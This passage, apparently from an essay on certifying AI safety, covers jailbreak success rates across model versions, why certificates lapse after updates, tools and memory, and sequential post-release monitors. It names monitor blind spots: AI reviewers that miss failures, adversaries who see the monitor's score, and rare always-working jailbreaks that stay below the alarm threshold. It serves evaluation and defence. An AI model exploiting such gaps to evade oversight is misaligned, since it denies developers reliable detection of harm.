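| Persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Both together | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Tree search, answered prompts only | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
| Persuasion, answered prompts only | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |

The attacks' success rate fell by half from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5, then rose above its Opus 4.8 level with Fable 5.1. An evaluator who correctly put Fable 5's average failure rate under these attacks below 3 per cent would have been wrong by a factor of almost three if they had applied that bound to Fable 5.1.

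The size of the reversal is uncertain, because Franco tested Fable 5.1 in a later round with a different attacker model. Some of Fable 5's advantage under tree search also came from leaving many prompts unanswered, but under persuasion the gap remains among answered prompts. Fable 5 did best regardless of how many judges had to agree, while whether Fable 5.1 or Opus 4.8 did worst depends on that number.

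Evaluators can't correct an old certificate by adding a fixed amount for each update, because an update can raise some failure rates and lower others. Fable 5.1 became much easier to persuade, but the success rate of tree search on child-safety requests fell from 10.2 to 5.5 per cent. Anthropic also reports mixed results in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, which did better than Opus 5 in long conversations about biological weapons but worse in those about surveillance and influence operations. The evaluator with 1,000 single-message attacks would therefore have to repeat all 59,000 clean trials for every new version.

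Even a version name may not identify which snapshot evaluators tested. The evaluation organisation METR (2026) published its findings on Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, but the findings date from 23 September and concern a snapshot labelled "Model 3 Early" in another METR report. A certificate has to identify the exact snapshot, and the developer has to confirm that that snapshot is the one deployed.

Filters can change while the weights stay the same. Anthropic says it gave Opus 5.5 a temporarily wider safety margin against jailbreaks while it works to reduce false alarms. If the company later narrows the margin, a bound from tests with the wider one will no longer apply. But tightening a filter that only blocks replies can't increase the rate of harmful answers to single-message attacks, so the old bound remains valid in that case. For the same reason, tests without such filters give a cautious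 bound for a system that has them.

A new tool, such as web search, changes the game. An attacker can put text on a web page that the model then reads, which gives the attacker another move. Like a fourth turn in the earlier three-turn example, this move can multiply the number of final positions by 30, and evaluators have to test all the new ones. Search results also change from day to day, so the probabilities at the chance nodes change too.

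Memory has a similar effect. Tests that clear it before each playthrough cover only new users. A regular user's model starts from one of many other states, and an attacker may have shaped that state over weeks of conversation.

### Monitoring after release

*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) proves that a certificate from a finished assessment cannot by itself bound failures if behaviour can change afterwards. The natural response is to keep counting failures after release and withdraw the model if there are too many. Because the developer will check the count repeatedly, the withdrawal rule must be always valid, meaning that its error guarantee holds however often anyone checks.

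A likelihood-ratio test has this property. The developer chooses an acceptable failure rate, say 1 per cent, and a worse rate to watch for, say 5 per cent. The test's score starts at 1 and changes after every playthrough.

1. After a failure, multiply the score by 0.05/0.01 = 5.
2. After a playthrough without a failure, multiply it by 0.95/0.99 ≈ 0.96.
3. If the score reaches 20, withdraw the model.

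As long as the true failure rate stays at or below 1 per cent, the expected score never rises. By Ville's inequality, the score then has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever reaching 20. The developer therefore has at most that chance of withdrawing an acceptable model, even if the monitor runs for years.

A monitor that watches for a single failure rate may never withdraw a model that steadily fails 2 per cent of the time, because with these settings the score tends to fall whenever the failure rate is below about 2.5 per cent. The number of failures above the acceptable rate can then grow in proportion to use. A mixture monitor avoids this by averaging the scores for many possible rates. Singh proves that if withdrawal is permanent, a monitor of this kind keeps excess failures to the order of √*n* after *n* playthroughs, ignoring logarithms. This holds for every possible sequence of results,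 so it doesn't matter when or why the behaviour changed.

With a standard mixture of rates above 1 per cent, the monitor would allow about 45 failures more than the expected 100 in 10,000 playthroughs, and about 460 more than the expected 10,000 in a million. In Singh's experiment with an adversary that could see the monitor's rule and current score, monitoring reduced violations from 12.00 to 3.81 per 24 assigned tasks. One drawback was that the system carried out fewer tasks after withdrawal.

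The monitor counts only detected failures. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains that developers typically have one AI agent review another's actions and written reasoning, and the institute's results suggest that this is becoming less reliable. As with an automated judge in testing, a reviewer that misses half of all failures doubles the bound. The bound also permits some failures before withdrawal, so it gives little assurance if a single failure could be catastrophic.

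The monitor also does not bound the worst-case failure rate. If an attacker has a jailbreak that always works and uses it in 100 of a million conversations, the overall failure rate rises by only 0.01 percentage points, and the monitor may never raise an alarm. A developer can run a separate monitor for each account. Suppose there are a million accounts, and each monitor tests an acceptable failure rate of 1 per cent against an alternative of 50 per cent. Five detected failures in a row on a new account are then enough to close it, while the chance of wrongly closing any account stays below 5 per cent. But on each account the attacker opened, the jailbreak would still work five times before the account was closed.
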